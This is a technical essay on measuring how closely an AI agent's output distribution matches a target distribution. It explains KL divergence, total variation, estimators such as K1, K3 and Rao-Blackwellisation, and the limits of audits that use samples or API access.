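# Checking whether an agent matches its target distribution: estimating and auditing KL divergence in high-dimensional outcome spaces

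## Goals written as target distributions, and how mismatch is measured

Designers usually express an agent's goal as a reward, a number assigned to each possible result, and train the agent to maximize the average reward. A goal can also be a probability distribution that specifies how often the agent should produce each result. The outcome space is the set of all possible results, which might be whole texts, sequences of actions or final states of the world. The distribution the designer asks for is the target distribution, p*, and the one the agent actually produces is the agent distribution, π.

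An agent with such a goal does well when π is close to p*, so an auditor has to measure how close they are. With only a handful of outcomes, the auditor can count how often each one occurs and compare the frequencies with p*. When the outcomes are texts or robot trajectories, there are too many to list, let alone to see each one often enough for this comparison, so the auditor has to judge the whole distribution from a finite sample of N outcomes.

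### From a reward to a target

A standard recipe turns any reward into a target:

p*(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of outcome y, and β is the positive temperature, which sets how sharply the target distribution concentrates on high-reward outcomes. Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities sum to one and is usually unknown in a large outcome space. For example, suppose a purchasing agent gets a reward of 4.6 for asking its owner before buying and 0 for buying unasked. With β = 1, the two exponentials are about 99 and 1, so the target is to ask 99% of the time and buy unasked 1% of the time. Halving β raises the odds of asking to nearly 10,000 to 1.

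When the agent is a language model, designers usually start from an existing model μ and multiply its probabilities by exp(r(y)/β), so that the target preserves μ's behavior except where the reward counteracts it. They can also specify the target p* directly, without a reward. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's distribution over answers, removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. If the model gives 30% to one correct proof, 10% to another and 60% to errors, the target gives 75% to the first proof, 25% to the second and 0% to errors.

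The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. The agent-to-target KL is

KL(π‖p*) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p*(y) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, and the sum averages the logarithm of that ratio over the agent's own outcomes. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the purchasing agent buys unasked 20% of the time instead of the target 1%, its KL is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.99), or about 0.43 nats.

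Much of the current training of language models already minimises this quantity. A common objective is the average reward minus β times KL(π‖μ), a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Substituting the definition of p* into that objective, as *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) does in a short appendix, gives

average reward − β KL(π‖μ) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p*)

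Since β log Z does not depend on the agent, raising the left side and lowering the agent-to-target KL are the same thing.

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) states the idea in its most general form. The agent's sensory inputs, actions and internal representations form one joint distribution, and the agent minimises the KL from that actual distribution to a target over the same variables. In plain control, the agent can lower the KL by seeking inputs that have high probability under the target, or by increasing the entropy of its inputs, which measures how widely they spread. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it notes that in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used family of methods, the target contains the environment's own dynamics as a factor. The designer therefore gives up direct control over outcomes,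 because their frequencies depend on the environment as well as the reward. An audit could find that an agent matches such a target exactly, even though it brings about outcomes at rates nobody chose.

In *f-Policy Gradients*, Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023) trained agents to match a goal distribution over states while moving through mazes or steering a robot arm. Here π is the distribution of states the agent visits, and the goal distribution in the simplest case puts all its probability on one location. Training minimises an f-divergence between the two, one of a family of measures that average a convex function of the density ratio and include KL. The conventional reward for such tasks, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, gives no guidance until the agent reaches the goal. The divergence gives guidance from the start because it pushes the agent towards states it has not yet visited. In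 the two harder of three mazes, agents trained on the agent-to-target KL succeeded more often than agents trained with the alternative shaped rewards. Matching differs most from maximising for goals with several separate peaks, which the researchers left to future work.

### The case for matching, and its limits

The argument for matching as a safety measure is that rewards are imperfect. When a reward is noisy or learned from data, the highest-scoring outcome may well rank first because of an error in the reward, and a maximising agent will seek out that outcome. A matching agent spreads its probability over everything that scores well, so it mostly produces ordinary good outcomes and few extreme ones. The idea has roots in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats action as a way of making the world fit a model. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning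 and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) distinguishes "evidence" from "divergence" objectives and uses the distinction to explain why some agents explore and seek information.

Recent work on reinforcement learning supports part of this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that trained agents settle on a few outcomes because their objective is to maximise expected return, whereas earlier researchers blamed poor exploration. *FlowRL* (2025) reports that a language model trained to match a reward distribution outperformed models trained with two standard maximising algorithms on mathematics benchmarks, by 10.0% and 5.1% on average. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 235 billion parameters.

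Critics answer that good decisions are rarely random. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze has no use for a spread over the ten shortest, and a designer who wants variety can reward it. The strength of this objection depends on how far one trusts the reward. A harder problem for the proposal is that the target itself may be concentrated. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers two outcomes that are equally likely under the starting model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the target makes the better outcome more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, so matching the target perfectly is practically the same as maximising reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) adds that a KL penalty does not make up for heavy-tailed errors in the reward,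 meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. An audit that compares π with p* will miss both problems because they are in p* itself.

### Total variation, estimators and bounds

KL divergence in nats is hard to interpret in practical terms. Total variation distance (TV) is easier to interpret because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. For the purchasing agent, TV is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so anyone who predicts the agent's behaviour from the target will misjudge the probability of any event by at most 0.19.

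Under Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2) for either direction of KL. *TMPO* (2026) uses this bound to guarantee that a trained model does not underweight any outcome by more than a stated amount. The purchasing agent's KL of 0.43 nats limits its TV to 0.46, which is a loose bound. KL can be infinite even when TV is tiny, and a small KL does not rule out a large relative error on a rare event.

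An estimate computed from samples can have both bias and variance. Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the audit, and variance measures how widely the results scatter from one repetition to the next. Suppose an auditor watches 100 purchases and reports the fraction that the agent made unasked. If the true rate is 0.20, these fractions average 0.20 over many audits, so the bias is zero. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.04. To avoid ever reporting a rate of zero, the auditor could add two imaginary purchases, one asked for and one unasked, before dividing. The results would then average 21/102, or about 0.206, which is a bias of 0.006, but their variance would be slightly smaller.

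A high-confidence bound is a number computed from the samples that falls above, or below, the true value with a stated probability. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the auditor can add √(log 20 / 200), about 0.12, to her observed fraction to get an upper bound with 95% confidence. If she counted 20 unrequested purchases in 100 samples, her upper bound on the true rate is about 0.32. The 95% confidence means that if she repeated the audit many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate.

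### What each direction of KL penalises

KL is not symmetric. The target-to-agent KL, KL(p*‖π), averages log p*/π over outcomes drawn from the target and can differ enormously from the agent-to-target KL. Most papers call the agent-to-target version "reverse" and the other "forward", but Agarwal and colleagues use "forward" for the agent-to-target version, so naming the direction in full is safer. In the table, the probability of buying unasked varies.

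| Target | Agent | Agent-to-target KL | Target-to-agent KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| one in a million | 20% | 2.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 20% | one in a million | 0.22 | 2.26 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1% | infinite | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 |

Agent-to-target KL grows large when the agent produces outcomes that have almost no probability under the target, while target-to-agent KL grows large when the agent almost never produces an outcome that has substantial probability under the target. Total variation distance (TV) barely changes when an outcome's target probability is one in a million instead of 1%.

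Collapsing onto one kind of outcome does increase an agent's agent-to-target KL, so *TMPO* slightly overstates the case when it says this direction allows such collapse "without penalty". An outcome the agent never produces adds nothing to the sum, but the probability it should have had goes to other outcomes, and their terms raise the KL. If the agent covers a share s of the target's probability in the right proportions and never produces the rest, its agent-to-target KL is −log s. This is 0.69 nats if the agent drops one of two equally likely solutions, and 0.11 nats if it drops a tenth of the target. The target-to-agent KL is infinite in both cases.

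Training nevertheless favours the agent-to-target direction because it requires samples only from the agent, which are easy to get, whereas the other direction is intractable for the usual targets (*Beyond Mode Collapse*, 2026). The choice affected performance when Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, using a range of divergences from one KL direction to the other. Models near the agent-to-target end were the most likely to succeed with a single attempt, while those near the target-to-agent end solved the most theorems when allowed 256 attempts.

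Textbooks call agent-to-target KL "mode-seeking" and target-to-agent KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues point out that these labels hold when the agent belongs to a family too limited to reach the target. A flexible enough agent, trained to the true optimum, reaches p* under either direction of KL. An auditor cannot assume the agent meets these conditions, and the two directions will generally give different values whenever some mismatch remains.

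### Targets with forbidden outcomes

Many of the goals one would most like to state include prohibitions, and a strict prohibition gives an outcome zero probability. If p*(y) = 0 and the agent gives y any positive probability, the ratio π/p* is infinite and so is the agent-to-target KL, as the fourth row of the table shows.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) analyses this for rewards that are 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. His strict target is the filtered model, which is the starting model with all invalid outputs removed. He compares it with the softened target that the exponential recipe produces at temperature β. As β shrinks, the TV between the two targets approaches zero, and so does the KL from the filtered target to the softened one. However, the KL from the softened target to the filtered one is infinite at every β above zero. For example,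 if half of the starting model's outputs are valid and β = 0.1, then by his formulas about one in 22,000 of the softened target's outputs are invalid. The TV is then 0.000045, while the KL from the softened target to the filtered one is still infinite.

Ordinary language models give some probability to every possible text, so their KL divergence from a strict target, which gives forbidden outcomes zero probability, is always infinite. It is infinite whether an agent breaks the rule once in a billion outputs or every time. An estimate from samples can also be too low, because the average will be finite if none of the auditor's N samples contains a forbidden outcome.

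One remedy is to replace the zeros in the target with a small floor, as Agarwal and colleagues do for goals that consist of a single point. This makes the KL finite, but its value then depends on the floor, so choosing the floor amounts to deciding how bad a violation is. If an agent gives a forbidden outcome 1% probability, that outcome adds about 0.09 nats to the KL with a floor of one in a million, and about 0.23 nats with a floor of one in a trillion.

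Softening the target can also change which agent has the lower KL. Dymetman compares two agents on a toy problem with five outcomes, three of them valid. The first produces 93% valid outcomes in nearly the right proportions, with a TV of 0.07 from the filtered target. The second produces 98% valid outcomes but almost always the same one, and its TV is 0.54. Each percentage point of invalid output adds 0.01/β nats to the KL to the softened target, so validity outweighs everything else when β is small enough. By his identity, the second agent has the lower KL when β is below about 0.06.

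### Why training does not do the checking

Training minimises KL(π‖p*), but the training record shows only how much the KL has changed, not how much remains. By the identity above, with β = 1, the objective equals log Z minus the remaining KL. If training raises the objective from 2.0 to 2.6, the KL has fallen by exactly 0.6 nats. If log Z is 2.7, only 0.1 nats remain and the match is good, but if log Z is 5, the same training curve leaves the agent 2.4 nats away.

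The same problem arises in variational inference, which approximates an intractable distribution with a simpler one. The review *Variational Inference* (2016) explains that the KL there cannot be computed, so one optimises it up to an unknown constant. *PAVI* (2023) ranks methods by that objective but notes that the objective gives no absolute measure of quality, so the paper also plots its results against solutions close to the known truth. Auditors of large agents rarely have a known truth for this comparison.

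Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of their method, an agent with zero loss has the intended distribution, but they note that this does not guarantee training will reach that point. They also found that replacing an earlier method's learned normalising constant with random numbers barely changed average accuracy (36.2% against 35.6%), so accuracy of that kind is weak evidence that a model has matched its target.

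In Dymetman's second toy experiment, the agent scored well but matched its target poorly. The outcomes are the 27 three-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet, and a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols agree. The agent chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the filtered target exactly. As Dymetman lowered β, the share of valid sequences rose to nearly 100%. TV from the filtered target first fell and then rose to about 0.67, although an agent with the same limitation can reach 0.37. At the lowest β, the agent produced a single sequence 99.6% of the time. Removing the limitation did not prevent this collapse at low β, because training moved towards a single sequence before it could get near the target. Dymetman could measure the mismatch because he could list all 27 sequences and compute every probability exactly.

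## What the auditor can observe and how outcomes are described

An auditor of a real agent has much less information than Dymetman had with his 27 sequences. She has N recorded outcomes, some statement of the target, and a rule for what counts as an outcome, such as the full text of a reply or only the answer on its last line. Sometimes she can also obtain probabilities. Her access to probabilities largely determines what she can estimate, and the outcome rule determines which kinds of mismatch she can find.

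### Four kinds of access

An auditor who has only samples runs the agent, records its outputs and compares them with examples from the target. A customer who uses an AI service through an interface and wants its answers to match a set of human answers is usually in this position. Samples alone are of limited use in a large outcome space. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) notes that even checking whether a distribution is uniform takes a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, which is about 10^15 samples for 100-bit strings.

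The auditor is better off if she also has the target's probabilities, which she can compute when the designer wrote the target as a formula. Simulated robots are a typical case. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated two-jointed arm towards a target distribution of fingertip positions, either a bell curve around one goal or a mixture of bell curves around two. They knew the target density at every point but not the agent's, so they estimated the agent's from sampled positions. If the formula lacks the normalising constant Z, the auditor can estimate the KL divergence only up to the unknown additive constant log Z.

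An auditor who holds a language model's weights can compute the agent's probabilities too. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the auditor can also compute the target's probabilities, she can calculate the exact density ratio for every sampled text. However, the weights do not fully determine the probabilities of a deployed service. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that the serving software affects them, and that repeating a query with the same beginning can return different probabilities.

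The weights also allow prefix queries, in which the auditor chooses the beginning of a text and gets the model's next-token distribution, or a token sampled from it. These let her examine situations that the agent rarely reaches on its own. For example, she could write half a transcript in which the purchasing agent has found a bargain and its owner is not answering, then read off the probability that it buys. For some tasks, prefix queries reduce the work an audit requires from exponential to polynomial in the length of the text.

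Commercial interfaces allow some of this, depending on the model. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion*, the interface can return the log-probability of each token in a reply and up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. However, a developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes prefill, where the developer writes the start of a reply and the model continues it, but some models do not support this.

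Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction, intended to stop people from training other models on Claude's reasoning without permission. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the interface rejects a request if the developer has changed the instructions, tools or messages before a block of reasoning. An auditor can have the block removed, but the model then continues without seeing it, so the query measures its behavior in a different situation. An outside auditor of the newest systems may have little more than samples, while the company that runs them can have all four kinds of access.

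### When the environment cancels out

Many agents act in an environment that responds to them. A trajectory τ is the record of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its probability under the agent is

π(τ) = P(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here P describes the environment's dynamics, meaning where it starts and how it responds to each action. Suppose the target consists of desired action probabilities p*(a|s) in the same environment. The target's trajectory probability then contains the same P factors, and they cancel in the density ratio:

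log( π(τ) / p*(τ) ) = Σₜ log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / p*(aₜ|sₜ) )

Averaging both sides over the agent's trajectories gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖p*) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ p*(·|sₜ) ) ]

E is the average over the states that the agent reaches at step t. The auditor does not need a model of the environment, because she only compares action probabilities in the states the agent visited. If the purchasing agent buys unasked 20% of the time instead of 1%, whatever the state, each purchase adds 0.43 nats. A run of 20 purchases then has a KL of about 8.6 nats, however the shops respond. Price and colleagues think this rule is the main reason people who compare language models usually measure KL. Total variation distance does not break down into steps this way.

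In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a target built from a reward also contains the environment's factors, so they still cancel in the ratio. However, the target makes lucky responses from the environment more likely than they really are. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. With β = 1, the target gives the rewarded side a probability of 73%. The agent cannot change the coin, so 0.12 nats of KL remain whatever it does, and an auditor should not attribute this divergence to the agent's choices.

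### When many trajectories lead to one outcome

Designers often care only about how things end. If the target is a distribution over final outcomes o, the auditor needs the agent's probability of each one:

π(o) = Σ π(τ), summed over all trajectories τ that end in o

A robot that chooses among 5 motions at each of 20 steps has about 95 trillion possible action sequences, too many to add up the terms one by one. The environment's factors do not cancel, because they differ between trajectories and the target over outcomes has no matching factors. The same robot will have a different outcome distribution on a slippery floor, even if its action probabilities in each state stay the same.

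Language models that reason before answering present the same difficulty. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could come before it. The log-probabilities of the visible answer depend on the one chain the model produced, so they do not give the auditor this sum.

### Grouping outcomes can only lower KL

Auditors cope with large outcome spaces by grouping outcomes into categories. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about what this does to KL: applying the same rule to the agent's outcomes and the target's outcomes can never increase the KL between them. For categories g, it follows from an exact identity:

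KL over outcomes = KL over categories + Σ π(g) KL( π(·|g) ‖ p*(·|g) )

The last term averages the mismatch inside each category. It is never negative, so the KL over categories is a lower bound on the full KL. A grouped audit can therefore show a mismatch, once the auditor allows for sampling error, but not a match.

The loss can be large. Suppose the target is for the agent to ask before 99% of purchases and to spread purchases evenly over 1,000 sellers, whether or not it asked. The real agent also asks 99% of the time but always buys from the same seller.

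| What the auditor records | Categories | Agent-to-target KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent asked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of ten equal groups the seller belongs to | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Whether the seller is the agent's favourite | 2 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| Whether the agent asked, and the exact seller | 2,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

An audit that checks only permission shows a perfect match between two distributions that barely overlap. The number of categories matters less than where the auditor puts the boundaries between them. Grouping outcomes loses none of the divergence if the density ratio is constant within each category, and preserving TV only requires separating the outcomes that the agent overproduces from all the others. The auditor will rarely know these boundaries in advance. She can search for them in one batch of samples, but she should then measure the divergence on a fresh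 batch, because a category chosen for looking unusual in the first batch may look that way only by chance.

Recording states instead of whole trajectories also groups outcomes. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) points out that different policies can have identical state distributions. For example, two robots circling a track in opposite directions at the same speed spend the same share of their time at every point. The KL over positions is zero, but the robots have no trajectory in common, so the KL over trajectories is infinite.

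The inequality can also give the auditor an upper bound on the KL over outcomes. A final outcome is a function of the trajectory, so if she can find a trajectory target whose endings follow p*, the KL over trajectories is at least as large as the KL over outcomes. She can often estimate the trajectory KL with the chain rule even when she can't compute the outcome probabilities.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

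Audits are simplest when there are only a few possible outcomes, because the auditor can count how often each one occurs. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sample from small distributions, with 200 separate calls for each. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model answered A every time, which gives a TV of 0.30 and an agent-to-target KL of 0.36 nats. When asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Across eight ways of prompting for samples, the average TV over five targets was between 0.43 and 0.52. The average TV was 0.03 when the model was asked to write out the whole distribution in one call.

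Access to token probabilities helped locate the fault. The log-probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens differed by 3.75 to more than 16 nats, depending on the target. A user would have to raise the sampling temperature to about 17 to turn a gap of 14 nats into a 70/30 split, but the interface allows at most 2.

Writing out a distribution that is already in the prompt is easy, so part of this contrast is unsurprising. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more convincing, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Its distributions differed from the real survey results by an average TV of 0.22 when it was asked for the whole distribution in a single request, and 0.46 when it simulated 100 respondents one at a time.

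Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to correct the fault by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A program extracts the stated outcome from each reply, so an outcome's probability is again a sum, now over all the texts that state it. They usually could not compute this sum, so they drew at least 500 replies per target and measured the TV between the observed frequencies and the target. Even a perfect sampler's TV after 500 draws averages about 0.02 for a fair coin and about 0.17 for 100 equally likely outcomes. Arabi and colleagues subtract this expected error and call the remainder excess TV.

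Before training, the model correctly named the family and parameters of at least 90% of the targets in five of six distribution families, but its median excess total variation (TV) in those five was still between 0.37 and 0.82. It gave heads a probability of 68% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time.

In training, each sampled outcome received a reward proportional to its target probability minus its frequency among the other samples. Excluding one family with many rare outcomes, this reduced the median excess TV on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.101. On 100 targets from families outside the training set, the median fell only from 0.589 to 0.376, so the model still sampled poorly on those targets. The model's probability of heads for the coin fell to 4.1%, which is still eight times the target.

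For rare outcomes, the reward had to reflect the size of the error as well as its direction. If an outcome has a target probability of 0.001, even one appearance in a group of 64 samples is far above its target rate. Arabi and colleagues calculate that a reward based only on direction would raise the probability of such an outcome to about 0.011. On the family with many rare outcomes, median TV ended at 0.60 with that reward and at 0.10 with the reward that also used the size of the error.

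Their evaluation leaves out replies that the program cannot read and reports their rate separately. Unreadable replies have zero probability under the target, so leaving them out can only lower the TV. A model that wrote nonsense 40% of the time and otherwise sampled exactly from the target would have a TV of 0 instead of 0.40. The omission made little difference on the training targets, where fewer than 1% of the trained model's replies were unreadable.

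### Testing for differences in meaning

Free text has no short list of outcomes to count, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare meanings in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They draw one group of k replies to an original prompt and a second group of k replies to an altered prompt or from a different model. They convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compute similarity scores for pairs within the first group and for pairs across the two groups, and measure the distance between the two sets of scores. To test whether chance could explain that distance, they repeatedly shuffle all 2k replies, split them into two new halves and recompute the distance. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the original one.

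In one experiment, several models answered a medical question with an added instruction to play a role. GPT-4's replies did not change significantly for any of four medical roles (distances of 0.20 to 0.25), a child (0.27) or a robot from the future (0.15). They did change significantly for a comedian (0.32) and a conference reviewer (0.28). The distance is well above zero even when the test detects no change, so it means little without a baseline, as with the TV of a finite sample.

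Similarity scores describe the texts only coarsely. A significant result is evidence of a real difference, but Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result does not show that the distributions are identical. When they compared other models with GPT-4, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. The others surely do not share GPT-4's distribution over texts, so either there were too few samples or the scores were too coarse to reveal the difference.

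The test can also miss a collapse onto one answer, the failure that Jang and colleagues found. Suppose the original model gives two different answers equally often, and the altered model always gives the first. Two original replies agree half the time, and so do an original reply and an altered one. The two sets of scores have the same distribution, so collecting more replies does not help detect the collapse. If the auditor swaps the models' roles, the collapse becomes visible, because two altered replies always agree while an altered reply and an original one agree only half the time. She should therefore run the test in both directions.

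## Estimating KL when probabilities can be computed

An auditor who can compute both π(y) and p*(y) for any outcome can run the agent N times and compute the exact density ratio for each outcome. She then has to estimate only an average, not the distributions themselves. She can do this in several ways, and their errors on the same samples can differ by many orders of magnitude.

### The plain average

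The agent-to-target KL is the average of log π/p* over the agent's outcomes, so the simplest estimator is the sample average, which the literature calls K1:

K1 = (1/N) Σᵢ log( π(yᵢ) / p*(yᵢ) )

K1 is unbiased if the KL is finite, and its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by N. The number of possible outcomes does not appear in this formula, which is why the method can work for texts and trajectories.

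Suppose each outcome is a list of 10,000 numbers. The agent draws every number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the target has mean 0.1 and the same standard deviation. Each number contributes 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, so the KL is 50 nats. The log-ratio of an outcome is 50 minus 0.1 times the sum of its numbers. That sum has a standard deviation of 100, so the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 10. With 100 samples, the typical error of K1 is 10/√100 = 1 nat, or 2% of the true value.

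K1's error is larger relative to the true KL when the mismatch is small. If each outcome were only one of these numbers, the KL would be 0.005 nats and the log-ratio would have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 20 times the KL. After 100 samples, the typical error would be twice the true KL, and about 31% of such audits would produce a negative estimate, even though KL cannot be negative.

### Schulman's control variate

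Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post that many training libraries now follow, proposed a remedy. A control variate is a quantity whose average one already knows, added to an estimator so that its noise cancels some of the estimator's noise. Let r = p*(y)/π(y). Averaged over the agent's outcomes, r equals 1, because the π in the denominator cancels the agent's probability and leaves the sum of p*. So r − 1 averages zero, and adding it gives

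K3 = (1/N) Σᵢ [ log( π(yᵢ) / p*(yᵢ) ) + rᵢ − 1 ]

The logarithm of r is never larger than r − 1, so every term is zero or positive and the estimate cannot be negative. In Schulman's test with one-dimensional Gaussians and a KL of 0.005, the control variate cut the standard deviation of a single sample from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times. At a KL of 0.5, the reduction was only from 2 times to 1.7 times. He also describes K2, the average of ½(log r)², which has about the same standard deviation as K3 but is biased, by 0.2% in the first test and 25% in the second.

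The control variate helps less as the KL grows, and eventually it increases the variance. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the variance of one log-ratio is 2·KL without the control variate and exp(2·KL) − 1 − 2·KL with it. These formulas reproduce Schulman's figures. In this Gaussian case, K3 has the lower variance only when the KL is below about 0.63 nats.

| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of one sample, K1 | Standard deviation of one sample, K3 |
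|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 148 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 × 10^21 |

The last row is the 10,000-dimensional example, where the variance of K3 is of order e^100. The estimator stays unbiased if r − 1 is multiplied by a coefficient other than 1, but here the best coefficient is 100/e^100, which amounts to leaving the control variate out.

An auditor who used K3 on this example would not notice anything wrong. In a typical sample r is around e^−50, so r − 1 is −1 to many decimal places, and 100 samples give an estimate of about 49 with an error bar of about 1. The estimate is one nat too low because it misses the contribution from outcomes where r is enormous, which the agent produces roughly once in 10^23 samples.

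K3 can also be biased when its variance is zero. If an agent produces only one of two solutions that are equally likely under the target, every sample has r = 1/2, so K3 is always log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats. The true KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats, which K1 gives exactly. K3 is biased here because r averages 1/2 over the agent's samples instead of 1. The average is 1 only if the agent gives some probability to every outcome the target can produce.

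Training software mostly avoids the explosion because it applies K3 to each token separately and sums the results. In the Gaussian example, applying the control variate to one coordinate at a time reduces the standard deviation of the sum to 0.71, compared with 10 for K1. The problem returns when the ratio covers a whole outcome. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains models that do not write from left to right, found K3 unstable on whole sequences and switched to K2.

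### Summing exact next-token divergences

If the agent produces outcomes step by step, the auditor can remove some of the noise completely. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use a classical technique called Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity by its exact average wherever someone can compute that average. At each position in a text, K1 uses only the token that the agent happened to choose. Their estimator goes through all the tokens the agent could have chosen there and computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

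RB = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ KL( π(·|yᵢ,<ₜ) ‖ p*(·|yᵢ,<ₜ) )

Here yᵢ,<ₜ is the part of text i before position t. The estimator applies the chain rule for trajectories, but uses sampled prefixes instead of averaging over all of them. It is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never larger than that of K1. It takes little extra computation, because a language model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to choose one. In the Gaussian example, a single sample gives exactly 50 nats, since every next-step KL is 0.005 regardless of the earlier steps.

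KL is harder to estimate for texts, because the next-token KL depends on the prefix and the prefixes are still random. Suppose an agent matches its target everywhere except in one situation, which it enters in one run out of 1,000. If the remaining steps in that situation add 1,000 nats, the KL is about 1 nat, but 100 samples will miss the situation 90% of the time and give an estimate of zero.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reference was a version trained on film reviews, and they trained a second version to write positive reviews. They measured the KL from the second version to the reference, averaged over 512 prompts, each the first few words of a review. The table gives the mean estimate and its standard deviation.

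| Estimator | 1 reply per prompt | 5 replies | 10 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| K3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| K1 with the best coefficient on r − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator has about half the variance of K1, so it needs about half as many replies for the same precision, though K1 was already accurate to within a few percent. K3, computed on whole replies, had about 16 times the standard deviation of K1, and its estimate was too low. Both problems came mainly from neutral and negative prompts, where the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that was far more likely under the reference model.

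Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but missing tail samples could also explain it. K3 differs from K1 only by the average of r − 1, so a gap of 0.48 means that r averaged 0.52 in their samples instead of the expected 1. This would happen if the outcomes with the largest ratios were rarely sampled.

They also used the two better estimators, K1 and the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, during training. Across five runs each, reward and KL varied widely with K1 but were consistent with the Rao-Blackwellised estimator. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at various penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao-Blackwellised estimator.

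The method needs complete next-token distributions from both the agent and the target, so an interface that returns only 20 alternatives per position is not enough. The target's next-token probabilities can be computed if it is another language model, but not if it is built from a reward on finished texts, because each probability then depends on the rewards of every possible continuation.

### Why a correct value can give a wrong gradient

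Developers use the same estimators in training, where they need the gradient of the KL, meaning how it changes with the agent's parameters. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that several open source projects and papers differentiate an estimate of the KL, which generally gives the wrong gradient.

A change in the parameters affects the KL in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each outcome, and it changes how often the agent produces each outcome. For any estimator k computed from the agent's samples, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

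∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

If a developer adds k to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the software differentiates k with the samples held fixed, so it computes only the first part of the gradient. Subtracting k from the reward instead gives only the second part. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares these two placements for K1 and K3.

K1 in the reward gives the right gradient. It leaves out the gradient of K1 on a fixed sample, but that term is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the agent's samples because probabilities sum to one. K1 in the loss uses only that term, so it adds only noise. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the target-to-agent KL rather than the agent-to-target KL.

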